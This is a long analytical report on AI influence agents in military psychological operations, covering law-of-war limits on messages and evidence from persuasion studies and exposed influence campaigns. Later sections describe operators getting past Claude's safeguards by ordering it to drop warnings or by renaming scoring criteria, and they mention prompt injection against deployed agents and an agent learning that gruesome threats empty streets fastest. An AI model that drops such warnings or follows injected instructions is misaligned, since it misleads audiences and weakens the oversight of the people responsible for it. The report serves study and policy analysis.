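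Evidence about the harm caused by exposing covert operations comes mainly from individual cases. The clearest is from Pakistan, where the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination program as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. According to Reuters, the program's discovery led to a backlash against an unrelated polio campaign, including attacks on health workers, and contributed to the return of polio.

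In the Philippines it is harder to separate the harm done by exposure from the harm done by the messages. If the posts discouraged anyone from getting vaccinated, they did so while the US role was still secret. Modern Diplomacy's *The secret US anti-vax scandal in Philippines is boiling* (2024) reports that exposure angered health professionals and led to a Senate hearing, and that witnesses the Senate had asked for avoided it. Neither source measures a lasting change in Filipino attitudes toward the United States. But the commands lost some of their freedom to act without diplomats, while the contractor kept its business.

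Exposing an AI network could also harm people who had nothing to do with it. Once the fishermen learned that some of their online neighbors were American software, they would have reason to doubt the real ones, including any who had honestly praised the reward for reporting mines. Opponents could also dismiss a genuine witness as fake.

A commander should therefore plan for exposure before releasing the first message. The law on covert action already requires such a plan in writing, but section 398 requires only that the Secretary tell Congress after a clandestine PSYOP leaks. For an agent, the plan would have to specify who shuts down the remaining personas, who preserves the records, and what the agent tells people who are still writing to it when the operation becomes public.

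## Rules of engagement and the law of war applied to messages

An approved program can still produce an unlawful message. For example, a leaflet may reach a permitted audience and name its sender correctly, yet threaten to shoot prisoners. No commander has the authority to approve such a threat, because commanders are bound by international law even though they can change the rules of engagement they write.

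### How rules of engagement work

Rules of engagement mainly concern force, and they must always comply with the laws of war, as Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) points out.

American rules of engagement start from a common baseline, the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the Secretary of Defense approves and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues. The latest version dates from 2005. The Department of Defense (2023) released a heavily censored copy after a Freedom of Information Act request.

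The standing rules are permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless it needs a superior's approval or a superior has restricted it. Commanders adapt them to a particular mission with *supplemental measures*, which are numbered permissions and restrictions. In one sample order, US forces must stay 50 nautical miles from the coasts of two fictional countries in a border conflict. In another, a task force asks for permission to use pepper spray because of crime in its area.

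A measure's number shows who can approve it. Measures 001 to 099 require the Secretary's approval. Combatant commanders can approve measures 100 to 199 unless the Secretary withholds that authority, and their subordinates can approve most higher-numbered measures unless a superior withholds it. Subordinates may tighten the rules but not loosen them, and must report any restriction they add to rules the Secretary has approved.

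According to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*, as many as nine levels of command may add detail to the standing rules before they reach a soldier on a pocket card. An AI agent could store the rules from every level in full, which no soldier can. But the standing rules include a warning to commanders that rules of engagement can never replace "their sound judgment", which an agent that only matches its actions to the text would lack.

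Hegseth attacked "stupid rules of engagement" in a speech to generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, and again at a news conference on March 2, 2026. Looser rules on force would not give any PSYOP program a new audience. Human Rights Watch has also complained that Hegseth has weakened the posts and mechanisms meant to keep US forces within the law of war. That complaint matters more for influence work because military lawyers review message series as well as air strikes, and weaker legal offices would affect both.

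### What the rules contain on influence

The uncensored parts of the 2005 rules contain little on information operations. At least three acts need the Secretary's authorization:

- offensive information operations that affect foreign safety or navigation devices in peacetime
- tactical deception that involves intruding on information systems
- the use of email or web pages for psychological operations

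The rule on email restricts the medium, regardless of what the message says. The Department of Defense gives no reason in the released text, but one likely concern is that online messages can reach Americans. The rule predates most social media, and it is unclear whether a private message in an app counts as an email or a web page. Later classified orders may have changed the rule.

Supplemental measure 023 lets combatant commanders approve PSYOP products, subject to any restrictions the Secretary specifies. The measure itself requires the Secretary's approval, which fits the chain of approval in the 2014 doctrine. Lower commanders also seem to have some powers in this field, because the measures for them include a section headed "Information Operations", but its contents are redacted.

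PSYOP programs and execute orders mainly govern influence messages, because rules of engagement were designed for the use of force. Joint Staff J7's *CAPSTONE Joint Operations Module*, teaching material for new generals and admirals, presents "non-kinetic activities" as a separate problem of authority alongside rules of engagement. The standing rules let a commander do whatever is lawful and not restricted, whereas a PSYOP program lets a unit address only the audiences it lists. If a programmer copied the logic of the standing rules into an influence agent, the agent could write to anyone not explicitly excluded.

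A unit commander always has the right to respond in self-defense to a hostile act. The standing rules define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force, so a false story about the unit does not qualify. A PSYOP team that wants to answer the story needs a program that covers the audience, even if the story is spreading quickly. An agent instructed to "defend" its unit online could easily miss this distinction.

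Planners must state in each program which rules of engagement apply. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) urges military lawyers and operators to "speak the same language" when they write such rules. If a program used an AI agent, software engineers would also have to learn the terms that lawyers and operators use.

### Ruses and perfidy

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, prohibits attacks on civilians but allows armed forces to try to influence them. *Foghorns of war* (Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha, 2023), by two legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that a party to a conflict may even urge civilians to oppose their own side. No rule in this body of law protects the truth as such. Some commentators have therefore called it "remarkably lenient" on disinformation, but the paper points to several rules that protect people's lives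 and dignity from harmful messages.

Many of these rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States signed but never ratified. The United States accepts some of them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. These include the rules on precautions in articles 57 and 58, according to Just Security.

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions permits ruses and prohibits perfidy. A ruse misleads an adversary, or tempts one into acting recklessly, without breaking another rule of the law of war. The treaty's examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Perfidy means killing, injuring or capturing adversaries by leading them to believe that the law protects them, or requires them to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that belief.

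In the war over the river crossing, the task force could lawfully use a ruse, such as broadcasting a fake radio conversation about an assault at the northern ford and then attacking in the south. It would be perfidy to use leaflets to promise conscripts safe passage over the bridge and then shoot them as they arrived. The perfidious leaflet might have exactly the same wording as an honest one, since the crime depends on what the sender plans to do to people who believe it.

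Invented personas need the same care. If an agent posing as Tomas, a fisherman, tells an enemy officer that the northern beach is undefended, this is probably a ruse. If Tomas invites the officer to a friendly meeting where soldiers are waiting to capture him, there is a strong case that this is perfidy, because the agent has used a false civilian identity to make the capture possible. Posing as a Red Cross worker would be worse still, because the protocol separately prohibits improper use of the red cross emblem, whether or not anybody gets hurt.

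### The decoy phones

In 2026 the Pentagon asked small businesses for a deception system that fits the idea of a ruse well. *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated 'personalities' for decoy cellphones* (Peck, 2026) reports that the request opened on September 23 and closed on October 21. The system would use AI "personas" to generate phone signals that resemble the behavior of real people, to fool enemy AI that searches phone traffic for patterns.

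Phones constantly give off data such as their location and device number. An enemy can use this data to learn people's routines, notice preparations for a mission and locate sensitive buildings. The request doesn't specifically mention personas that talk to anyone, so the project is closer to a dummy tank than to an influence agent. The treaty lists decoys among its examples of ruses. Enemy software sees the signals first, but that makes little difference if the aim is to mislead the enemy's forces.

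A commander could still use the phones unlawfully. If soldiers made their phones look like civilians' phones to get close to an enemy and kill him, they might commit perfidy. If they put phones that imitate an army headquarters in an apartment block, they might draw fire onto the residents. A small company could build both versions with the same software.

The phones would count as military deception rather than PSYOP, so a PSYOP program would not authorize them. The 2005 rules let combatant commanders and the subordinates they designate conduct tactical deception. But the Chairman reviews plans that could, for example, misrepresent American foreign policy or significantly affect a country that isn't the target.

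### Threats meant to spread terror

Article 51(2) of Additional Protocol I prohibits acts or threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. A message that frightens civilians can still be lawful if it has a different primary purpose. "We will bomb the rail yard tonight, so stay away" will scare people who live nearby, but its purpose is to keep them alive. Article 57 requires an effective warning before an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. An agent must not send "No family in this city will live to see Sunday", because that threat is not meant to protect anyone.

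A false air-raid alarm contains no explicit threat. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha write that hacking a communication network to spread false alarms could still be unlawful if the aim is to keep residents in terror or drive them out. They note that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted a commander of war crimes for deliberately spreading fear among a city's inhabitants.

The law allows more pressure on enemy soldiers. The task force may tell the conscripts that its artillery has found their trenches. It may not threaten to kill, rape or torture captured or wounded soldiers, or announce that it will take no prisoners. Such a threat is unlawful even if nobody intends to carry it out.

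The terror rule does not cover every frightening falsehood. The American posts about pork gelatin in the Sinovac vaccine exploited a religious fear, but they did not threaten violence. Rules of engagement would need a separate ban on health scares to keep an agent from making posts like these.

The "primary purpose" test is hard to apply to an agent that learns from results. Its operators may want residents to leave a district before a battle, and the agent may learn that gruesome threats empty the streets fastest. The messages would then look like attempts to spread terror, even though the operators' purpose was evacuation. Software has no purpose of its own in the legal sense, so a court would probably examine what the officers ordered and what they knew about the messages.

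### Constant care for civilians

Article 57 requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians during military operations. The term "military operations" covers more than attacks, and plausibly includes an influence campaign in support of combat. The duty can therefore apply to a message that harms nobody directly.

Suppose the agent tells villagers to leave by the eastern road. The message is lawful and useful if the task force has checked the road and agreed not to shell it. But if nobody asked the artillery, the advice may send families into a bombardment. A sender can break this rule through carelessness, without intending any harm.

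An agent can also put civilians in danger by asking for help. If it asks a resident to photograph enemy trucks, troops who catch him may regard him as a spy. If the resident is a child, another set of rules applies. ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) reports that parties to recent conflicts have used social media and messaging apps to recruit children or use them in hostilities. An agent that asks every friendly account for troop locations could do this by accident if some of the accounts belong to children.

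Aid workers have additional protection. An agent may accurately report that an aid group misused money, but it may not invent a story that the group's trucks carry weapons if that could be expected to provoke attacks on the drivers. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha add that disinformation meant to obstruct humanitarian work is hard to reconcile with the law even if it leads to no violence, because the parties must let approved relief operations proceed.

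### Encouraging violations, and showing prisoners

A party to a conflict must not encourage others to break the law of war. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The CIA had supplied the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, with a manual on psychological operations in guerrilla warfare. The court found that the manual encouraged unlawful acts in circumstances where such acts were likely or foreseeable.

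The task force may therefore tell the conscripts, "Your generals have abandoned you. Refuse their orders." It may not tell them to shoot any of their officers who have surrendered, or urge villagers to burn the homes of people who helped the enemy.

The court's attention to circumstances matters for an agent that adjusts its words to each person. "Make the traitors pay" might be empty talk on a football forum, but violence is foreseeable when the same words appear in a chat group whose members have just posted their neighbors' addresses. The agent may have more information about the group than any officer, since it has read the whole conversation, but that information helps only if somebody has designed the agent to stop in such cases.

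Truthful messages can be unlawful too. The Third Geneva Convention protects prisoners of war against "insults and public curiosity", and publishing their images, interrogations or letters will often violate that protection. The rule protects a prisoner's dignity, his safety and his family's safety. The surrender program may describe the food and medical care that prisoners receive. But an agent seeking persuasive material might choose a video of a named conscript eating dinner, which could expose his parents to revenge at home.

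### Outside armed conflict

The law of war applies only in armed conflict, and much influence work happens in peacetime. The US standing rules require American forces to follow the "principles and spirit" of that law in all other operations, but this is an American policy. The international rules that do apply in peacetime are less precise, and governments disagree about them.

The principle of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another on matters that each state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice treated coercion as the essence of unlawful intervention. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of cyber law by experts convened by a NATO-affiliated center in Estonia, distinguishes coercion from persuasion, criticism and propaganda. On this view, an agent may tell foreign voters that a port deal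 with China will ruin their fishing grounds, but it may not tell thousands of them that their government has postponed the election, because people who believe it lose the chance to vote.

New Zealand's government took a broader view in 2020. It said a state might violate the principle, for example, by running a prolonged and coordinated disinformation campaign that significantly undermines public health efforts in a pandemic. The Sinovac campaign could fit that description if its effect was large enough. On a narrower view, nobody coerced the Philippine government, which went on buying the vaccine, and its citizens could still choose to take it.

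The broader view is persuasive when a lie removes a choice, as with the false election date. It is harder to apply when a lie only makes one option less attractive, since much ordinary propaganda does that. Agents make the question more pressing because they can easily sustain a long, coordinated campaign.

States also disagree about sovereignty. Britain's government argued in 2018 that sovereignty creates no rule against cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention. France argues that it does. The Tallinn Manual also treats sovereignty as a rule, which a state can break by interfering with functions that belong to another government, such as running an election. France might therefore conclude that an agent posing as a foreign election office violated sovereignty, while British lawyers would ask whether the agent had coerced anyone.

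*The Oxford Statement on International Law Protections in Cyberspace*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (ELAC), has been signed by more than 100 international lawyers. It says states must refrain from influence operations that violate sovereignty or non-intervention, but does not specify which operations those are. It also says international law prohibits propaganda for war and incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence on national, racial or religious grounds. Katz (2021), in *Information Operations in International Humanitarian and Criminal Law*, notes that the statement defines its subject broadly, as any use of digital resources to change or reinforce an audience's attitudes. That definition would cover a video about mine safety as well as a fake news site.

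The lawyers write that states must respect the human rights, including freedom of thought, privacy and health, of people "within their jurisdiction". A woman in Manila who reads posts from Tampa is not clearly within American jurisdiction. The United States has long maintained that the main treaty on civil and political rights does not bind it outside its own territory. The signatories also want each government to protect its people from other states' operations, but the Philippine government could hardly have done so without knowing who was behind the posts.

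Red Cross work has so far concentrated on digital dangers other than influence operations. A draft resolution for the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent (2024) acknowledged that states hold "diverse views" on how parts of the law of war apply to digital technology. In July 2026 the ICRC named six digital threats to civilians, and influence operations were not among them. But it asked governments to consider whether existing law is sufficient for "increasingly autonomous" digital capabilities or whether those capabilities need additional limits, a question that also arises for influence agents.

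### Is an influence agent a weapon?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit, in some or all circumstances, the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" they study, develop or acquire. If the article covers influence agents, these states need a legal review before they adopt one.

An agent that writes messages is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, because it does not injure anyone by itself. "Means of warfare" is broader and can include equipment that supports an attack. "Method" is broader still and refers to how a force fights. The best argument for a review is that perfidy and terrorizing civilians are both prohibited methods of warfare, and an army can use either through messages alone. The ICRC also cites the International Court of Justice for the view that the law of war covers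 all forms of warfare and all kinds of weapons, including future ones.

The argument against requiring a legal review of these agents is that persuasion is not warfare, because it involves no violence. Armies do not generally treat a printing press as a weapon, and if every new way of addressing an audience needed a review, so would a new leaflet design. A review might also achieve little, because almost any agent can send lawful messages, so the lawyers would approve it and leave the dangerous decisions to the people who use it.

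Whether an agent is a method of warfare that a state should review probably depends on its task. An agent that tells fishermen about floating mines in peacetime is not a method of warfare. An agent that finds individual enemy soldiers online and lures them to places where troops can kill or capture them is part of an attack, and a state should review it. Campaigns that urge soldiers to surrender fall between these two and are the hardest to classify.

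The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, so Article 36, which requires legal review of new weapons, does not bind it as a treaty rule. The Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy, and it could also review influence agents without calling them weapons. No government appears to have published a legal review of an influence agent.

### What a machine could check

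Some of these rules prohibit particular content, which a program could look for in a draft. Others depend on facts that do not appear in the message.

| Rule | What a checker could find in the draft | What else it would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| No threats to kill or abuse prisoners | The threat | Local slang and euphemisms |
| No exposing prisoners to public curiosity | A face, name or private letter | Whether the person is a prisoner |
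| No improper use of the red cross emblem | The emblem | Whether the unit has a right to use it |
| No encouraging violations | An open call for unlawful violence | Who will read it and what they are likely to do |
| No terrorizing civilians | A threat of violence | The sender's main purpose, and whether an alarm is real |
| No perfidy | A promise of safety or a claim to protected status | What the troops plan to do to people who believe it |
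| Constant care | Advice to move, gather or collect information | Where the fighting will be and who will follow the advice |
| Non-intervention | False voting instructions | The scale and effect of the whole campaign |

The checks near the top are the most promising. A language model can recognize most threats to prisoners, including many that a list of banned words would miss, though it may still miss threats that use new slang. For the checks further down, the model can only flag a message for someone who knows more. "Cross the bridge at dawn without your weapon, and you will be safe" would read the same whether it was an honest offer, an ambush or a careless mistake.

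A unit could give the checker more information, such as the artillery's plans for the next day, so that it could block advice that would send people into a bombardment. Putting those plans in an agent that talks to strangers would be dangerous, because an opponent might trick it into revealing them. A separate checker that returns only "send" or "do not send" would be safer, but its decisions could still reveal something about the plans. If the agent recommends five crossings on Monday and refuses to mention one of them on Tuesday, an enemy who notices may guess that the missing crossing will be shelled.

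## What AI influence agents have been shown to do

In recent experiments, language models changed people's stated opinions in conversation more than champion debaters did. Propagandists use such models to run news sites and fake accounts with very few staff. But most of the campaigns AI companies have exposed reached few real people. As of early December 2026, no public evidence appears to show an agent planning and running a whole campaign without human direction.

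### The parts of an agent and the decisions they replace

An influence agent monitors online discussion, models audiences, drafts messages, posts them, measures the response and revises its approach. At each step it makes a decision that an analyst, writer or officer in a PSYOP unit would otherwise make. Operators outside the armed forces have already automated most of these steps. The examples below come from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes nine influence operations whose accounts it had closed.

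| Step | Decision it replaces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Which conversations deserve attention | An operation linked to an Iranian exile group collected posts from more than 500 channels |
| Audience modeling | Whom to address | A Turkish company's platform profiled voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies |
| Drafting | What to say | A French advertising agency's system rewrote real news stories with a different slant for each country |
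| Posting | When to release a message | A lone operator's software in Bangladesh scheduled videos a month ahead |
| Measuring response | Whether the message worked | The Turkish company's platform counted likes and views |
| Revising | What to say next | The exile group's agent answered people in live conversations |

The exile operation comes closest to what SOCOM has asked for. Anthropic links it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement. The operators had an agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then talk to the activist's contacts in the same style. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize that software was involved. The agent stored its instructions in files that carried over between sessions, so it could keep producing content without a person directing each session.

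People still supervised the work, with a committee approving material and managers reviewing it. None of Anthropic's nine cases involves an agent that studied its own results and then chose a new audience or objective.

### Persuasion in conversation

The best evidence on drafting and replying comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. The study involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

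The average difference was 9.4 points. The estimate for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people 41 percent more than a 200-word message written by the same model. About two-fifths of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

Leaflets and posters are comparable to the 200-word message. A conversation's extra effect comes from the replies, which nobody can approve in advance because they depend on what the other person says.

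More information about each participant helped surprisingly little. The researchers gave models people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. That is weak support for the psychological profiles many planners want, though the study only tested how to argue with someone already in the conversation. Profiles may be more useful for deciding whom to contact.

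A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its training did. Ten times as much computing power predicted a gain of about 1.6 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to choose each reply from at least 12 candidates by predicting which would be most persuasive. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so a small army or a contractor could build a persuasive agent without a large AI company's help.

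A second set of experiments compared AI with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and were paid for preparation as well as results.

| Human persuaders | Opinion change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
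|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, no individual human score exceeded the AI's average.

The AI's advantage came from speed and length. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An agent on a platform with short messages might therefore be no more persuasive than a very good debater, although an army could use the agent in 10,000 conversations at once, which it could not do with a person.

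Only one of these experiments measured behavior rather than opinion. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and an AI each asked people to donate real money to Save the Children, and the AI was more than three times as effective. That is stronger evidence than a change on a rating scale, but giving money to a well-known charity is much easier than deserting from an army or reporting a smuggler.

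All the participants had also agreed to take part in a study. In the 2025 experiments, they could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that people would keep up such demanding discussions in ordinary life, and a fisherman who gets a 294-word message about floating mines can close the app.

Results from Britain may not apply elsewhere. Schroeder and Badji (2026) write in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that unequal training data for African languages may affect both AI influence campaigns and the defenses against them. Many likely audiences for military influence operations speak languages in which nobody has run a comparable experiment.

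### More persuasive, less accurate

The 2025 study also checked 466,769 factual claims that the models had made. A language model with web search rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. The researchers compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. But under that instruction, only 62 percent of claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In one experiment, 56 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 70 percent under others.

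In the most persuasive conditions, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7 percent of them, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. Across all conditions, it averaged 5.6 claims per conversation, 16 percent of them inaccurate, or about one inaccurate claim per conversation. At the higher rate, an agent would make roughly 66,000 inaccurate claims in 10,000 conversations without anyone ordering it to lie.

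The inaccuracies do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Models were more persuasive when they made more claims, whether or not the claims were true. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of opinion change.

A commander might therefore lose little persuasive effect by insisting on accuracy. If that average held, deleting every inaccurate claim from the most persuasive conversations would remove about 2 of the 15.9 points. This is a rough estimate, because the study did not test such a filter. A filter would need reliable facts to check against, and those are often scarce in a war.

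### Teams of agents

Some researchers expect teams of agents, which SOCOM also wants, to be far more dangerous than single chatbots. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that "swarms" of cooperating agents could infiltrate communities, imitate their members' behavior and create a false impression of consensus. They base this warning on what the technology can already do, not on measurements of a working swarm, and they treat the eventual impact as undecided.

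Daniel Thilo Schroeder, who led that article, reviewed the evidence again with Badji in October 2026, and they found "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They define a malicious swarm as a coordinated, persistent and adaptive system of several agents. This definition excludes both people who use AI to write posts and centrally managed networks of fake personas. By that standard, most of the campaigns exposed so far are not swarms.

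Experiments with several agents do not show how the agents would affect people. The University of Southern California simulation described earlier is evidence that agents can coordinate, but the audience in it was also software.

Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected organizations in April 2026, could run an influence campaign. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, by hugobowne, summarizes the results. The test scored the model on 70 criteria in each of two scenarios. The fully trained model refused both tasks from the start. In the assessment of its underlying ability, the model did better than earlier models but still depended on people for most steps. It could not effectively manage personas and networks or coordinate the delivery of content by itself.

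Those limits may not last, because developers have released stronger models since April. A military unit could also work around the limits by using ordinary software to manage accounts, as the Turkish company did with about 1,000 fake ones, and using the model only for writing and conversation.

### GoLaxy and the operation against Iran

The Chinese company GoLaxy offers a nearly complete influence system, at least on paper. In 2025, Vanderbilt University researchers uncovered a set of its internal files, now available in the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *The GoLaxy Documents*. The files describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas, according to a Lawfare discussion with the researchers. DiMolfetta reports in *Researchers detail new 'gray zone conflict' in AI-driven Chinese propaganda*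 that the company had profiles of at least 117 sitting members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans.

It is less certain how much of this system worked, and the files are weak evidence that GoLaxy changed anyone's mind. The researchers link GoLaxy to campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, but Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government controls it directly. Benson (2026), one of the researchers who revealed the files, writes in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* only that GoLaxy "claims" to have worked for Chinese intelligence and the military.

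The campaign against Iran's government has a clearer connection to military action. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), an investigation by the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, describes more than 50 fake X profiles that urged Iranians to revolt. According to the findings quoted in *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (Schneier, 2025), the operators created the network in 2023 but hardly used it before January 2025. They appear to have timed at least some of its posts to Israel's strikes on Iran that June.

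On June 23, Israeli forces bombed Evin Prison in Tehran. One of the accounts posted an AI-generated video at 11:52 a.m. local time, minutes after the attack began, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims*. Fittarelli and colleagues concluded that an Israeli government body, or a contractor working closely with one, was most likely responsible.

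AI made the video cheap to produce, but the timing probably required information from people. If the operators prepared the video beforehand, somebody must have told them about the strike in advance. A military that wanted an autonomous agent to do the same would have to give it secret attack plans or let it react to breaking news within minutes. An agent that reacted to news might publish before anyone confirmed what had happened.

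### Output, audience and effect

Propagandists can now produce a great deal of text, but it may go unread. AI companies use the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six, to rate how far the operations they find have spread. Category One content stays within a single community on one platform, while Category Four content has reached mainstream media. Even a high rating does not show that people believed the message, because the scale measures only how far it spread.

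Anthropic's September report describes the first four operations in this table. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes the last two, which OpenAI exposed in October 2026.

| Operation | What AI produced | Audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | No real people, as far as Anthropic could tell | 1 |
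| About 70 fake news sites run by a French agency | Most of at least 8,913 articles, in about 20 languages | Little visible engagement | 2 |
| Fake news videos in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Several channels, with no sign of a wider audience | 3 |
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Daily scripts and posts | Listeners to an FM station and readers of local news sites | 4 |
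| Seven fake Iranian journalists | Edits to long articles, pitches and comments | About a dozen publications, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers | 4 |
| A fake Russian research center in Latin America | Mostly internal reports, plus some forged documents and audio scripts | False claims that led to fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

The Latin American operation, one of the October cases, was rated Category Five (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*), the first such campaign OpenAI had disrupted. The operators used ChatGPT chiefly to write reports for an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), so it was not mainly an AI content campaign. Much of the center's published research came from local employees who apparently did not know they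 were working for Russians. OpenAI said the October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

Six operations are too few to establish a pattern, but OpenAI also found something close to a natural experiment. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, who generated seven tweets from a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on different X accounts. One posted by an account with over 600,000 followers had more than 150,000 views, while another posted by an account with 827 followers had 57. Since the tweets all came from the same prompt, OpenAI concluded that follower numbers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text.

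Other cases from 2026 fit that explanation. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a fake institute, supposedly based in Israel, that ranked countries by "sovereignty" and favored Russia. Typical AI-written posts promoting it drew few views, while the operators' Telegram channels had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Anthropic found that the operations with the widest real audiences distributed their content through state media, which had audiences long before the operators had language models.

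There is almost no evidence that these operations changed people's behavior. Neither company measured whether an operation altered a vote, a protest or a decision to enlist. Governments in Latin America noticed the false claims and officially denied them, but those denials don't show that citizens acted on the claims. The Turkish company's dashboard recorded millions of views for one Malaysian politician, but Anthropic could not verify the figures, and the same system let its users order artificial views.

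The companies' reports are also incomplete. Anthropic usually finds an operation while people are still building it and can see little of what happens after the content leaves its systems. It closed several accounts before the operators could attract an audience, so those operators failed partly because they were caught early. Operators who run models on their own computers may never appear in these reports.

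One Chinese case shows some of what the companies miss. A user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later used ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help in planning it. The wider effort used locally run AI models and thousands of fake accounts, but it still employed at least hundreds of people.

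### Failures that would reach the commander

The 2025 study compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which OpenAI had trained differently but sold under the same name. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. If a commander had approved an agent that used the earlier version, a software update could have made it more persuasive and less accurate without any change in its orders.

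Stored instructions can cause a different kind of drift. The Iranian exile operation kept lists of approved sources and banned words in shared files, which its operators updated over time. Such files make an agent consistent, but a mistake in one would affect every later conversation until somebody corrected it. If the floating-mines agent stored the line "rewards arrive within a week", it would keep promising prompt payment after the navy had run out of money.

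Human operators sometimes bypass a model's safeguards. In one operation tied to Russian state media, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the operator told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed. In the Central African Republic, when Claude objected to scoring radio employees on their politics, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and continued. A superior who saw only the finished product would not know about the warnings or the objection.

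Those cases involved the agent's own operators, but outsiders can interfere too, as Khlaaf warned. Anthropic's report notes in its section on cyberattacks that criminals already attack deployed AI agents with "prompt injection", hiding instructions in material the agents will read. A hostile reader might use this to make an influence agent insult its audience or repeat the enemy's story under the unit's name.

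Planners also want to test messages on simulated audiences before sending them. The model that chose among replies in the 2025 experiments works similarly, predicting how people will react based on training with 56,283 real conversations. It improved the open models by 2.3 points, but the commercial ones showed no measurable gain in one study and a gain of only 0.8 points in another. Hackenburg and colleagues think it would do better with more replies to choose from.

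That model was trained on data from the same kind of people it later had to predict, an advantage a military simulation would often lack. For the conscripts on the river, planners might have only a few dozen prisoner interviews and some intercepted messages. A language model can still play a frightened conscript convincingly with so little data. But if it draws on films and foreign news reports, it may lead planners to believe that the men fear their officers when they actually fear being shot after capture. The leaflet would then work in the simulation but fail at the bridge, and planners would not find out why until they had real prisoners to question.

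### Whether AI makes campaigns worse

These cases give a good deal of support to Emerson Brooking's complaint in The Intercept that AI makes influence campaigns "stupider." The French agency's 70 sites produced thousands of articles that few people read. They also published nearly identical stories within three minutes of one another, which helped Anthropic recognize them as a network. OpenAI's investigation of the fake Israeli institute began with AI-generated posts and uncovered the whole operation, so using ChatGPT helped expose work that people had spent months building.

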